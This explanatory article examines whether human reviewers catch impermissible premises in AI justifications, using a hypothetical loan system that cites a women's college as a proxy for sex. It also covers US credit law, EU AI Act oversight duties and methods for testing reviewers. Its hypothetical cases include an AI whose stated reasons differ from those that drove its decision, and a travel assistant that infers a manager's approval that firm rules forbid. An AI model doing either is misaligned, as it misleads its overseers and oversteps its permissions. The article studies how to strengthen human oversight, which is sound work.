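# Can people checking AI systems detect impermissible premises in the justifications they are given?

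## What a justification contains, and which premises it may not use

Banks, employers, hospitals and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make, or help make, decisions about people. Many of these systems now give reasons for their decisions in ordinary language. Often a person, the *reviewer*, has to check a decision before it takes effect, and can accept, reject or correct the system's output.

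The familiar worry is that a reviewer will trust an AI system and approve a wrong answer. A reviewer can also approve a right answer that the system has defended badly. The *outcome* is the answer, decision or action that the system puts forward. The *justification* is the set of reasons the system states for the outcome, and a *premise* is any statement or assumption used in the justification to support the outcome. An *impermissible premise* is one that the justification may not use, either because it is invalid or because a rule prohibits it.

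### One loan, three checks

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI system to screen personal loan applications. The system refuses one applicant on the grounds that her debts are 52% of her income, that she attended a certain women's college, and that graduates of that college repay late more often than other borrowers. All three facts are true, and the refusal is correct because the bank's policy is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 45% of their income.

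The policy also forbids staff and software to hold an applicant's sex against her, whether openly or through a *proxy*, a feature that looks permitted but stands in for a prohibited one. Attendance at a women's college is a proxy for sex because almost everyone who attended one is a woman. A lender that marks applicants down for it marks down almost only women, so the bank's system may not use it as a reason.

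A reviewer who wanted to be thorough would have to make three separate checks on this file.

| Check | Question | What the reviewer compares | Result for the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the decision right? | The decision with the lending policy | Passes: 52% is above 45% |
| Facts | Are the factual claims true? | The claims with payslips, college records and repayment data | Passes |
| Premises | May the justification use each premise? | Each reason with the evidence for it and the rules on permitted reasons | Fails: the college stands in for sex |

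A justification with the correct outcome and accurate facts may still use impermissible premises, and part of the reason is logical. The debt figure and the 45% limit are enough to justify the refusal. A conclusion that follows from two statements still follows when others are added, so the refusal would be correct even if the system had also cited the applicant's religion or star sign. A reviewer who confirms the refusal therefore learns nothing about the rest of the justification.

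Whether a premise is true also doesn't determine whether a justification may use it. A rule against using a fact applies even when the fact is true, and it matters most when the fact is both true and predictive. A lender that relied on a false statistic about a college would lose money and have its own motive to stop. The rule is needed because a lender that relied on an accurate statistic might profit.

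### Invalid and prohibited premises

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, lists grounds for suspecting a decision. These include the use of logically irrelevant inputs, inputs that social norms forbid, and proxies for either. Impermissible premises divide into much the same two kinds.

An *invalid premise* is made up, unsupported, or irrelevant to the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose the bank's system refuses a man because his employer is about to lay off staff, but nothing in his file or any other source available to the system mentions layoffs. Even if the claim turns out to be true, the system had no grounds for it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon, which is irrelevant to the decision even if the surgeon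 has the phase right.

A *prohibited premise* is one that a law, a policy or an instruction forbids as a reason, even though it may be true, well supported and predictive. For example, a lender might turn down a newly married woman of 28, reasoning that women in her position often have children and then earn less. US credit regulations forbid the lender to use that statistic, even if it is sound. Similarly, an AI assistant that books travel for a firm might charge a $900 flight to the company card because the manager approved a similar flight last month. She would probably approve this one too, but the firm's instructions require a fresh approval for anything above $500 and forbid the assistant to infer approval from earlier trips.

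To catch an invalid premise, a checker needs subject knowledge and some patience with the argument, but catching a prohibited one requires knowing the rule, which expertise in credit risk doesn't teach. Dropping a prohibited premise may also make a bank's predictions a little worse, which whoever wrote the prohibition accepted, whereas the bank loses nothing by dropping a made-up one. A premise can have both faults. If the claim about late repayment had come from the records of nineteen graduates, it would have been unsupported as well as prohibited.

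Leaving out a factor that ought to count is a different fault from using an impermissible premise. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention a lender that refuses a loan without looking at the applicant's credit report. Even if every premise in the lender's justification is permissible, the justification is incomplete.

### Stated and operative premises

A justification may not report what led the system to its outcome, though the discussion so far assumes that it does. An *operative premise* is a consideration that in fact led the system to its outcome, whether or not the justification states it. The bank's system might have marked the applicant down for her college and then produced a justification that mentions only her debts. Or it might have mentioned her college when only the debt figure had affected the outcome. In either case, a reviewer who had only the text would misjudge what led to the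 outcome. People are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons after the fact, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, and experiments have found similar inaccuracies in language models.

An explanation, on their account, should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced or settled the output. Among other things, it should show whether changing a factor would have changed the decision. In the loan case, if the women's college is replaced with a mixed one and the debts stay at 52% of income, the system still has to refuse, so the college looks harmless. But for an applicant from the same college whose debts are 40% of her income, the same replacement might turn a refusal into an approval. A test on a single file can therefore make a premise look harmless when it decides other files, and this is most likely where the outcome was right for some other reason.

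A stated premise deserves a reviewer's attention even if it did not affect the decision. The bank may give it to the applicant as a reason for refusing her loan, and loan officers who read many such justifications may come to see an applicant's college as a legitimate consideration.

### Where the prohibitions come from

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main source of rules on impermissible premises in US credit decisions. Congress passed it in 1974 to prohibit discrimination by sex or marital status and widened it in 1976. Creditors may not discriminate because of an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, because the applicant's income comes from public assistance, or because the applicant has exercised rights under the Consumer Credit Protection Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer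 lending, sets out the details in Regulation B, which it last amended in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, published on 22 April 2026.

Under the current text published by the CFPB, a creditor may not consider a prohibited basis in any system of evaluating creditworthiness, apart from listed exceptions, the main one being age. A statistically sound credit scoring system may use age as a variable if it does not count an elderly applicant's age against her, but it may not use any other prohibited basis.

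Some clauses ban a premise almost word for word. A paragraph in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, covers the childbearing example above. It bars creditors from making assumptions, or using aggregate statistics, about how likely any category of people is to bear or rear children. The CFPB's official interpretations add that a creditor must judge income from part-time work, alimony, retirement benefits or public assistance by the applicant's actual circumstances, not by group statistics. Neither clause makes an exception for accurate statistics.

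In 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test", also called disparate impact, from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice that was neutral on its face could be illegal if it fell disproportionately on a protected group, even if the creditor meant no harm, unless it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well. The CFPB reasoned that the statute does not mention effects and that the older reading relied only on legislative history. The official commentary now covers neutral criteria only where they function as proxies designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected characteristic.

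Before the change, a rejected applicant could have challenged the college premise for its effect on women, even if no one at the bank intended that effect. Now she would have to show intent to discriminate, and if a model picked out the college by itself from years of repayment records, it is far from clear whose intent that would be. Several people who commented on the draft rule made this point about AI-driven credit models. The CFPB replied that proxies and pretexts for discrimination remain unlawful, that liability for effects might burden the developers and users of AI models, and that Congress had made the choice. The college premise is therefore of doubtful legality under Regulation B, but the bank's own policy plainly prohibits it.

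Mortgage lenders still have to watch for claims about effects, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows them. Some state laws allow them too. The change also may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which three other organisations joined, challenges the new rule in a federal court in Washington. The plaintiffs did not seek a preliminary injunction, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, so the amended text has applied since 21 July 2026. The two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027.

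The law also limits the reasons government agencies may rely on. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency had acted arbitrarily when it repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The first kind of arbitrary decision the opinion lists is one that relies on factors Congress did not intend the agency to consider. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court accepted that he had the power to add the question and that the evidence before him could support doing so, but it sent the decision back because the record showed that the reason he gave was contrived and was not the one behind his decision.

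These doctrines bear on AI because agencies now use it widely. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact". In his account, American law came to require records and stated reasons so that courts and the public could oversee experts who knew more than they did. He doubts how well this has worked, because courts have increasingly checked procedure instead of substance. A reviewer who checks only that a justification is present makes the same mistake.

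The remaining prohibitions come from private sources. Companies that develop AI models publish documents on how the models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model spec. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) object that the key decisions behind these documents are often opaque and get too little public input. They propose that AI systems should at a minimum comply with the legal rules that would bind a person doing the same job, including anti-discrimination law. The *deployer*, the organisation that puts a system to use, adds its own limits, including on what the system may assume and which permissions it may treat as given. The $500 rule for the travel assistant is one example. These limits make review harder. A credit officer can look up Regulation B, but a deployer's limit may be in instructions that the reviewer has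 never opened and that have recently changed.

### Why the reasons matter when the outcome is right

The woman with debts at 52% of her income would have been refused anyway, so a reader may reasonably ask what harm the extra premise does.

The premise matters partly because it can cause errors in other files. The applicant with debts at 40% qualifies under the bank's policy, but the system may wrongly refuse her if it counts her college against her. A reviewer who notices the premise in the earlier file, and can get it corrected, can prevent that error. If the reviewer checks only for wrong outcomes, they can't catch the problem until the qualified applicant is refused, and they must then recognise that refusal as a mistake among many sound ones.

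The bank also owes the woman it refused an explanation. ECOA requires creditors to disclose their principal reasons for denying credit, as the Federal Reserve Board and FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Risk-Based Pricing Regulations* (2011) restate, and Regulation B's official commentary requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the creditor actually considered. An applicant can act on a true and lawful reason, for example by paying down her debts and applying again, but she can't change where she went to college. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when knowing whether it was a mistake has some value, and when there is some reason to suspect one. On their view, a forbidden input or a proxy for one adds to that suspicion even before anyone has shown that the outcome was bad.

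American courts have overturned an agency's decision because of its reasons and later accepted the same result. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court judged an order of the securities regulator solely on the grounds the regulator had given, found them inadequate, and sent the case back. The regulator reached the same result on different grounds, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

There is a serious case for ignoring reasons and judging systems by their results. Explanations take time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Stated reasons are also unreliable, and the law sometimes does without them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point to strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries its badly designed product causes, whatever thinking went into the design. A bank checking whether its system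 disadvantages women could compare how often the system refuses men and women across fifty thousand files. That comparison might reveal an operative premise that no justification mentioned, which a reviewer reading one file at a time could never find.

Much of this objection is right, and a sensible bank would run the comparison as well. But strict liability works because the injury is obvious and money can partly repair it. The applicant at 52% cannot point to a wrong outcome. Counting errors also requires knowing which outcomes were wrong, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that for many decisions under human oversight the true, unbiased outcome is difficult or even impossible to identify. In US credit law, the objection has become weaker since July 2026, because an unintended disparity no longer breaches Regulation B by itself. A dispute over a proxy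 now depends largely on what the lender intended.

The objection holds where the outcome is easy for anyone to check, mistakes are easy to reverse, and no rule governs the reasons. If a chess program finds the winning move but explains it with nonsense, the bad explanation does little harm.

### What EU law will require of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires *providers*, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to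 assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority to carry it out.

Annex III of the Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use, so a European bank using the loan system described above would fall under Article 14. The duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028.

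Lawyers who have studied the provision doubt that it will be easy to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain *aware* of automation bias, not to prevent it, and that some of the causes lie in how the deployer organises and motivates its staff. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, adds that a regulator can see whether a firm appointed and trained an overseer but can hardly see whether that overseer is capable of overturning a bad output.

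Measures of *over-reliance* can also miss impermissible premises, because the term ordinarily means accepting an AI system's output when the reviewer should have rejected it. A reviewer who approves the refusal at 52% and overlooks the college has accepted a correct outcome, so she has made no error on that measure. A bank could therefore show that its reviewers resist automation bias very well without learning whether any of them would have caught the premise.

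The requirement to interpret the output correctly comes closest to covering this case, at least where the justification is part of the output. AI safety researchers have a more demanding aim called *informed oversight*, in which the overseer knows the reasons behind an output as well as the output itself. The bank's reviewer would then know whether the college had influenced the system's decision, not just whether the justification mentioned it. The abilities listed in Article 14 do not guarantee this. An overseer could understand the system's limits, interpret the refusal correctly and have full power to reverse it, but still not know which premises had led to it.

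## How to test whether reviewers notice an impermissible premise

A bank's records can't show whether its reviewers noticed the women's college premise, because approving the refusal at 52% counts as a correct decision. To find out, the bank has to give reviewers a mix of sound justifications and ones it knows are faulty, then record which ones they flag.

No published experiment appears to have asked people to review a language model's justifications while the experimenters varied premises, facts and outcomes separately. Several studies have done parts of this, and together they supply much of the method.

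### The rule and the answer key

A test starts with a written rule that a reviewer could apply to a file. "Do not discriminate by sex" is too vague, because each reviewer must decide whether it covers mentioning a college that almost only one sex attends. A usable rule would forbid citing an applicant's sex, or any feature that almost only one sex has, as a reason for or against a loan. It would also list similar-looking premises that reviewers should accept, such as the fees the applicant still owes that college. A rule against invalid premises has to define what counts as support, for instance by requiring every claim to trace back to a document the system had.

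Experts who know the rule then work separately to label every premise as permissible or impermissible, without knowing which ones the tester planted. Their labels serve as the answer key for the reviewers. If two compliance officers can't agree on whether the college stands in for sex, a reviewer who accepts that premise hasn't clearly made a mistake, so the tester should publish how often the experts agreed and leave disputed premises out of the main count.

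Percentage agreement makes experts look more reliable than they are when most of the items they check are sound. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the study that comes closest to the full test, annotators checked 800 chains of AI reasoning for missing steps, contradictions and invented details. They agreed on 96.6% of the chains, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.87. These figures imply that the annotators would have agreed on about three-quarters of the chains by chance.

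Agreement can be much lower than that. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged whether 40 data analyses by AI agents contained major methodological errors, with three reviewers per analysis. Their agreement averaged 0.30 on AC1, a similar scale. Much of the difference is probably because they had to judge a whole analysis, whereas Park and colleagues' annotators looked for three listed faults, which is a reason to base the answer key on a narrow rule.

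*Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can find flaws in the designs of machine learning experiments, has a useful way of validating planted flaws. A human reviewer sees the original design and the altered one side by side, without knowing which is which, and picks the sounder one or answers "unclear". The reviewer then learns what the flaw was and judges it valid, ambiguous or invalid. Because the choice comes first, a persuasive description of the flaw can't influence it.

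### Planting the premise

The tester takes a justification that the experts have passed as sound and changes one premise. In the loan case, a good control replaces the sentence about the college with a permissible one of the same form. Deleting the sentence would leave the control shorter and with one reason fewer, and reviewers might react to that. One version states that the applicant attended the college and that its graduates repay late more often than other borrowers. The other states that she missed two payments on an earlier loan and that people who have missed payments repay late more often than other borrowers. Her file should contain both facts in either version, so that only the justification changes.

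No reviewer should see both versions of a file, since comparing them would reveal the change. Half the reviewers get one version and half get the other, and the groups swap roles on the next file. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) used this design with 505 people in *Label Over Logic?*. Each participant read 32 comments on news articles, half of them containing a logical fallacy. For a given article, some participants saw a fallacious comment and others saw a sound one. The two comments were separate texts, so they could differ in style as well as logic. Swapping only one sentence reduces such differences in style.

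Reviewers also need enough information to catch the fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers of an assistant that recommended restaurants. Each recommended restaurant either met all the customer's criteria or failed exactly one, and the evidence always included the customer review that revealed the failure, so the overseers could not miss it for lack of information. In the loan test, the reviewer should have the lending policy and the applicant's file, unless the point is to test whether she remembers the policy.

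Language models can write the planted versions with little effort, but their wording may reveal the fault. The prompt in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) asks a model for a correct answer with a wrong explanation and bans phrases such as "flawed" and "subtle error". Park and colleagues edited as little as possible, usually one sentence, and had a model confirm that the edit had introduced only the intended fault. People still need to check the results, since annotators who then reviewed 120 edited chains found the intended fault in 95.8% and an unintended extra one in 3.3%.

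### Crossing premises with outcomes and facts

A reviewer may read a justification more critically when she already thinks the decision is wrong. To measure this, the tester needs cases with wrong outcomes as well as right ones. The tester also needs cases with false facts, to see whether a reviewer who catches factual errors also catches impermissible premises. The premise can be permissible or impermissible, the outcome right or wrong, and the facts true or false, which gives eight combinations. Small changes to the loan file produce all of them. In every case the system refuses the loan, and the bank's limit is still 45%.

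| Outcome | Facts | Debts in the applicant's file | Debts given in the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 52% of income | 52% |
| Right | False | 52% of income | 58% |
| Wrong | True | 40% of income | 40% |
| Wrong | False | 40% of income | 52% |

Each row comes in two versions, one with the sentence about the college and one with the sentence about missed payments.

A wrong refusal based on true facts is awkward to write, because true premises that are enough to settle the matter can't lead to a wrong outcome. The justification therefore needs some other flaw. Here the flaw is the step from 40% to a refusal, and a reviewer may flag that step and overlook the college. In mathematics, valid steps from a problem's own premises never reach a wrong answer, so *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) covers only the other three combinations of answer and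 reasoning.

A made-up claim usually fails the factual check too, so a reviewer could catch it without thinking about premises. To test invalid premises separately from factual errors, the tester needs claims that are true but irrelevant, such as the applicant's star sign, or claims that happen to be true although nothing in the file supports them. Prohibited premises are easier to separate from factual errors because they are prohibited even when true.

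### What to tell reviewers and what to ask them

A bank should test reviewers both with and without a warning to look for impermissible premises, because the first test measures whether they can find one when they try and the second measures whether they notice one during ordinary work. Reviewers who do well only after a warning know the rule but don't apply it unprompted, so more training in the rule may not help them much. The two conditions need separate groups, or the unwarned round has to come first, because reviewers will remember the warning.

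Existing studies mostly fall in between. Park and colleagues asked every participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and Nahar and colleagues first gave theirs a short introduction to fallacies. Because participants in both studies knew that errors were possible, their hit rates may overstate how often they would notice errors if they were only asked to approve a decision.

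The tester should also tell every reviewer the same thing about who wrote the justification. Nahar and colleagues labelled the same comments as the work of a human, an AI system or some mixture of the two, and participants rated their logic from 1 to 5. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 under the human label, 2.53 under the AI label and 2.40 with no label. Ratings of the matched sound comments hardly changed, so the human label had made people worse at telling bad arguments from good ones, not just more generous. Without the sound comments, there would be no way to tell these two effects apart.

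A rejection alone is weak evidence that the reviewer noticed the premise. She may reject the refusal at 52% because she thinks the 45% limit is harsh, and a careless scorer would credit her with spotting the college. Reviewers should therefore mark the sentence they object to and briefly name the fault, and graders who don't know which version each reviewer saw should score the answers. Chen and colleagues call a rejection that names the criterion actually broken a *right-reason hit*, and 98% of their overseers' catches met that standard. The overseers' explanations also helped to diagnose wrongful rejections. When the evidence had no labels showing which restaurant each customer review described, about 60% of the wrongful rejections cited that problem, which was a fault in the display that the experimenters could fix.

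The answer form should separate the decision from the reasons, because the right response to the woman's file is to uphold the refusal but strike the college from the reasons. Reviewers can't do that if they can only choose "accept" or "reject". The warned group could instead answer three explicit questions, about the outcome, the facts and the premises. Those questions would effectively warn the unwarned group, so that group might get a decision box and an open field for changes to the letter.

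The same scoring rule has to apply to both kinds of justification. If a hit requires the reviewer to flag the planted premise, only flagging a premise should count as a false alarm, and a complaint about the 45% limit should count as neither.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The *hit rate* is how often reviewers flag justifications that contain an impermissible premise, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often they flag sound ones. Neither rate is very informative alone. For example, a reviewer who flags every justification has a hit rate of 100%.

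Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, combines the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory assumes that each justification makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that she flags it if her suspicion passes a cut-off. It also assumes that her suspicion follows one bell curve for justifications with impermissible premises and another for those without. If she can tell the two kinds apart at all, the first curve is centred on a higher level of suspicion.

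*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between them. To calculate either, the tester converts each rate into a z-score. The z-score of a proportion is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the curve below it. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The formulas are:

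d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer flags sound and impermissible justifications equally often. A positive c means she is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means she flags readily.

In an invented example, the bank's reviewers check refusals that are right and refusals that are wrong, with these results.

| Invented results | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | c |
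|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right outcomes | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Wrong outcomes | 85% | 40% | 1.04 | −0.25 | 1.29 | −0.39 |

When the outcome is wrong, the reviewers are slightly worse at telling impermissible justifications from sound ones, even though their hit rate is much higher. Their hit rate rises because they lower their cut-off for flagging, so far that they also flag two in five sound justifications. On the same assumptions, a reviewer shown one sound and one impermissible justification together would correctly tell which is which about 86% of the time with a d′ of 1.53, and about 82% with a d′ of 1.29.

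Overall accuracy would also hide the change. With equal numbers of sound and impermissible justifications, these reviewers are right 75% of the time in the first condition and 72.5% in the second, although they behave very differently. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that two designs for AI-assisted decisions can produce equal performance while leaving people with different thresholds for acting.

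Two technical problems often arise with d′. A reviewer who flags all eight planted premises has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items, so eight out of eight becomes 8.5 out of 9, or 94%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. With the correction and eight items of each kind, even a perfect reviewer scores a d′ of only about 3.2. The formulas also assume that both bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, d′ can change when only the cut-off has moved, so a small difference like the one between 1.53 and 1.29 should be treated with some caution. Asking reviewers how confident they are in each flag lets the tester check this assumption.

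### The closest existing experiment

Park and colleagues found much the same pattern as in the invented example. They showed each of 800 online workers a single case: a picture and description of a social situation, an AI model's reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The verdict either matched or contradicted the label in an existing dataset. The reasoning either had no flaws or contained an invented detail, a contradiction or a missing step. The paper doesn't report d′, but it can be calculated from the published rates.

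| Reasoning | Flagged when verdict right | Flagged when verdict wrong | d′ when right | d′ when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | | |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The workers flagged every kind of reasoning more often when the verdict was wrong, including reasoning without errors. Park and colleagues suggest that some of them took their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning. The left-hand column is the worrying one for a bank, because the workers missed about half the invented details when the verdict was right.

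The fall in d′ is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, the 4% is about four people, and one or two more would change d′ noticeably. All three comparisons also use the same two false-alarm rates, so they aren't independent. The rise in flagging is much better supported.

The experiment also differs from the full test in ways that matter for the loan. It used either an invented detail or a missing step, so it didn't vary facts and premises separately. None of the premises was true but forbidden by a rule. Workers didn't have to explain their answers, so it's hard to know how many of their flags were for the right reason. Answers were also scored against a dataset's moral labels, which are much more open to dispute than a lending limit of 45%.

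### When impermissible premises are rare

Experimenters often make half of their items faulty because this gives the most information for a given budget. A bank's reviewers may meet an impermissible premise far less often. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 justifications contain one, and that the reviewers perform as in the invented example with right outcomes. They catch 12 of the 20, but they also wrongly flag 98 (10%) of the 980 sound justifications. About 11% of their 110 flags are correct.

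The same reviewers would look excellent in an experiment where 500 of 1,000 justifications were impermissible. They would catch 300 of the 500 and wrongly flag 50 of the others, so 86% of their flags would be correct. Their sensitivity and criterion are the same in both cases.

The bank could ask its reviewers to flag only when they are surer, but they would then miss many more impermissible premises. With a d′ of 1.53, and if the bell curves hold that far out, reviewers could get half their flags right only by raising the cut-off until they caught about 8% of the impermissible premises, which is fewer than two of the twenty. The bank could instead accept the false flags and have somebody check each flagged file again, which is practical if the second check takes a minute but impractical if it takes an hour.

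Reviewers may also read less closely when impermissible premises are rare, because someone who has passed two hundred sound justifications in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be sound. An experiment in which every second justification is faulty can't detect this effect.

### How many reviewers a test needs

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a warning about premises raises the hit rate from 60% to 70%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if there is one, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of judgements needed in each arm, meaning in each of the warned and unwarned groups:

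n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Only judgements on justifications with a planted premise count towards the 353.

The formula treats the judgements as independent, but one person's judgements are usually correlated because a careful reviewer tends to be careful on every file. If each person judges eight relevant files and the correlation between their judgements is 0.1, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 600 judgements per arm. That takes about 75 people per arm, or 150 in all. Each person must also judge sound files so that the study can measure the false-alarm rate. A session might therefore contain sixteen files.

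Estimating sensitivity (d′) takes more data than estimating a hit rate. By the usual approximation, detecting a fall in d′ from 1.53 to 1.29 takes about 1,100 judgements of justifications with a planted premise and 1,100 of sound ones for each type of outcome, before allowing for correlation between judgements by the same person. A bank with twelve reviewers can roughly estimate how often they miss impermissible premises, but it can't reliably detect such a small difference in sensitivity.

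The number of different files matters too. If the bank collected a thousand judgements of one college sentence, it would learn mostly about that sentence. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgements on only 19 tasks, and they rightly treated the task as the unit for their statistical tests.

### How such tests mislead

The planted faults may be too obvious. Chen and colleagues' overseers caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors, depending on how much reasoning accompanied the recommendation, which left almost no room to see what improves or reduces detection. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer's ability. If reviewers catch 90% of premises that mention an applicant's sex outright, that is weak evidence that they would notice premises that refer to it indirectly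 through the applicant's college. A small trial run helps the tester find items of medium difficulty, but dropping every easy item would make the reviewers look worse than they are.

If the faults are too frequent, reviewers come to expect them and start searching, including the ones who received no warning.

Researchers often test lay people instead of professionals because they are cheaper to recruit. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers and warn that payment can replace the stakes of the decision as the main motive. An online worker doesn't have to face the applicant or answer to a regulator. She also lacks a professional's years of learning what lenders may consider, so testing lay people on prohibited premises may mostly measure how well the tester explained the rule. Lay people could do worse or better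 than professionals, since a credit officer rushing through a backlog may read less carefully than a stranger paid a bonus for accuracy.

Reviewers may recognise the planted version by its style, even if it contains no telltale word. The inserted sentence might be longer than the sentences around it or slightly different in tone. To check for this, the tester can show the justifications to people who have neither the rule nor the files and ask them to guess which ones were altered. If they do better than chance, reviewers may be reacting to something other than the premise.

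If a test finds that reviewers notice nothing, the test itself may be unable to detect when they do. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted faulty logic in research papers and found no significant effect on the reviews that AI systems wrote. Their comparison set of "oracle" reviews did change significantly, which showed that the measure could detect a review's response to a fault. With human reviewers, the tester can run a similar check by telling a few of them exactly what the fault is and confirming that their responses are then scored as having caught it.

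### Seeding known cases into live review

Reviewers who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than usual. A bank can avoid much of this by *seeding*, which means adding prepared files with known faults to the reviewers' ordinary queue. The reviewers know that the bank does this but not which files it has prepared. This tests the bank's actual reviewers under their normal deadlines, with bad premises about as rare as usual. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes detecting and overriding erroneous outputs among its measures of effective oversight. A seeded file can test both, by showing whether the reviewer flagged the college and whether the letter to the applicant still mentioned it.

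Seeding is slow if the bank keeps seeded files rare. Measuring a hit rate near 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 judgements of seeded files. A reviewer who checks fifty files a day, one in a hundred of them seeded, would need about 184 working days to make that many. Ten reviewers together would need less than four weeks, so the method is better for measuring a team than for ranking its members. Using more seeded files would be faster but would also make bad premises more common. Adding ten to the earlier thousand files would raise the share with bad premises from 2% to 3%.

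The bank has to stop seeded files before they lead to letters, credit-bureau enquiries or entries in its lending statistics. It should also seed sound files, to measure how often reviewers flag them wrongly. If a reviewer loses her bonus for missing a planted premise but isn't penalised for a false flag, she will sensibly flag everything doubtful, and without the sound files the bank will see only the rising hit rate.

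Seeding tests reviewers only on the kinds of premise that the bank thought to plant. To find other kinds, experts have to reread a random sample of the real files that reviewers didn't flag. At the rates in the invented example, 8 of the 890 unflagged files would contain an impermissible premise, so experts who reread 100 of them would expect to find about one.

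## Invalid premises behind correct answers: what people catch

School mathematics is convenient for studying invalid premises because answers are objectively right or wrong, and a correct answer doesn't make a bad step valid. Sun and colleagues asked people and AI models to grade solutions that reach the right number through invalid reasoning. Their experiment covers the outcome check and part of the premise check. It doesn't prohibit any true premises, so it provides evidence about invalid premises but not prohibited ones.

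### Four ways to spoil a solution

Sun and colleagues took sound worked solutions and introduced one of four kinds of flaw into each, keeping the correct answer. Only two of the four kinds involved an invalid premise.

| Flaw | What the experimenters did | Invalid premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premises | Cut information from the question, so that the solution uses figures with no source | Yes |
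| Missing reasoning | Removed a necessary step | No, a step is absent |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in a random order | No, the statements are sound but out of order |
| Circular reasoning | Had a model replace the calculation with learned-sounding text that assumes the answer | Yes |

In one item, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The task is to find how far he cycled between the stops. The solution calculates that 60 − 20 = 40 miles remained after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the answer. That is correct, but the solution leaves out the step that gets from 40 to 25, which is subtracting the last 15 miles.

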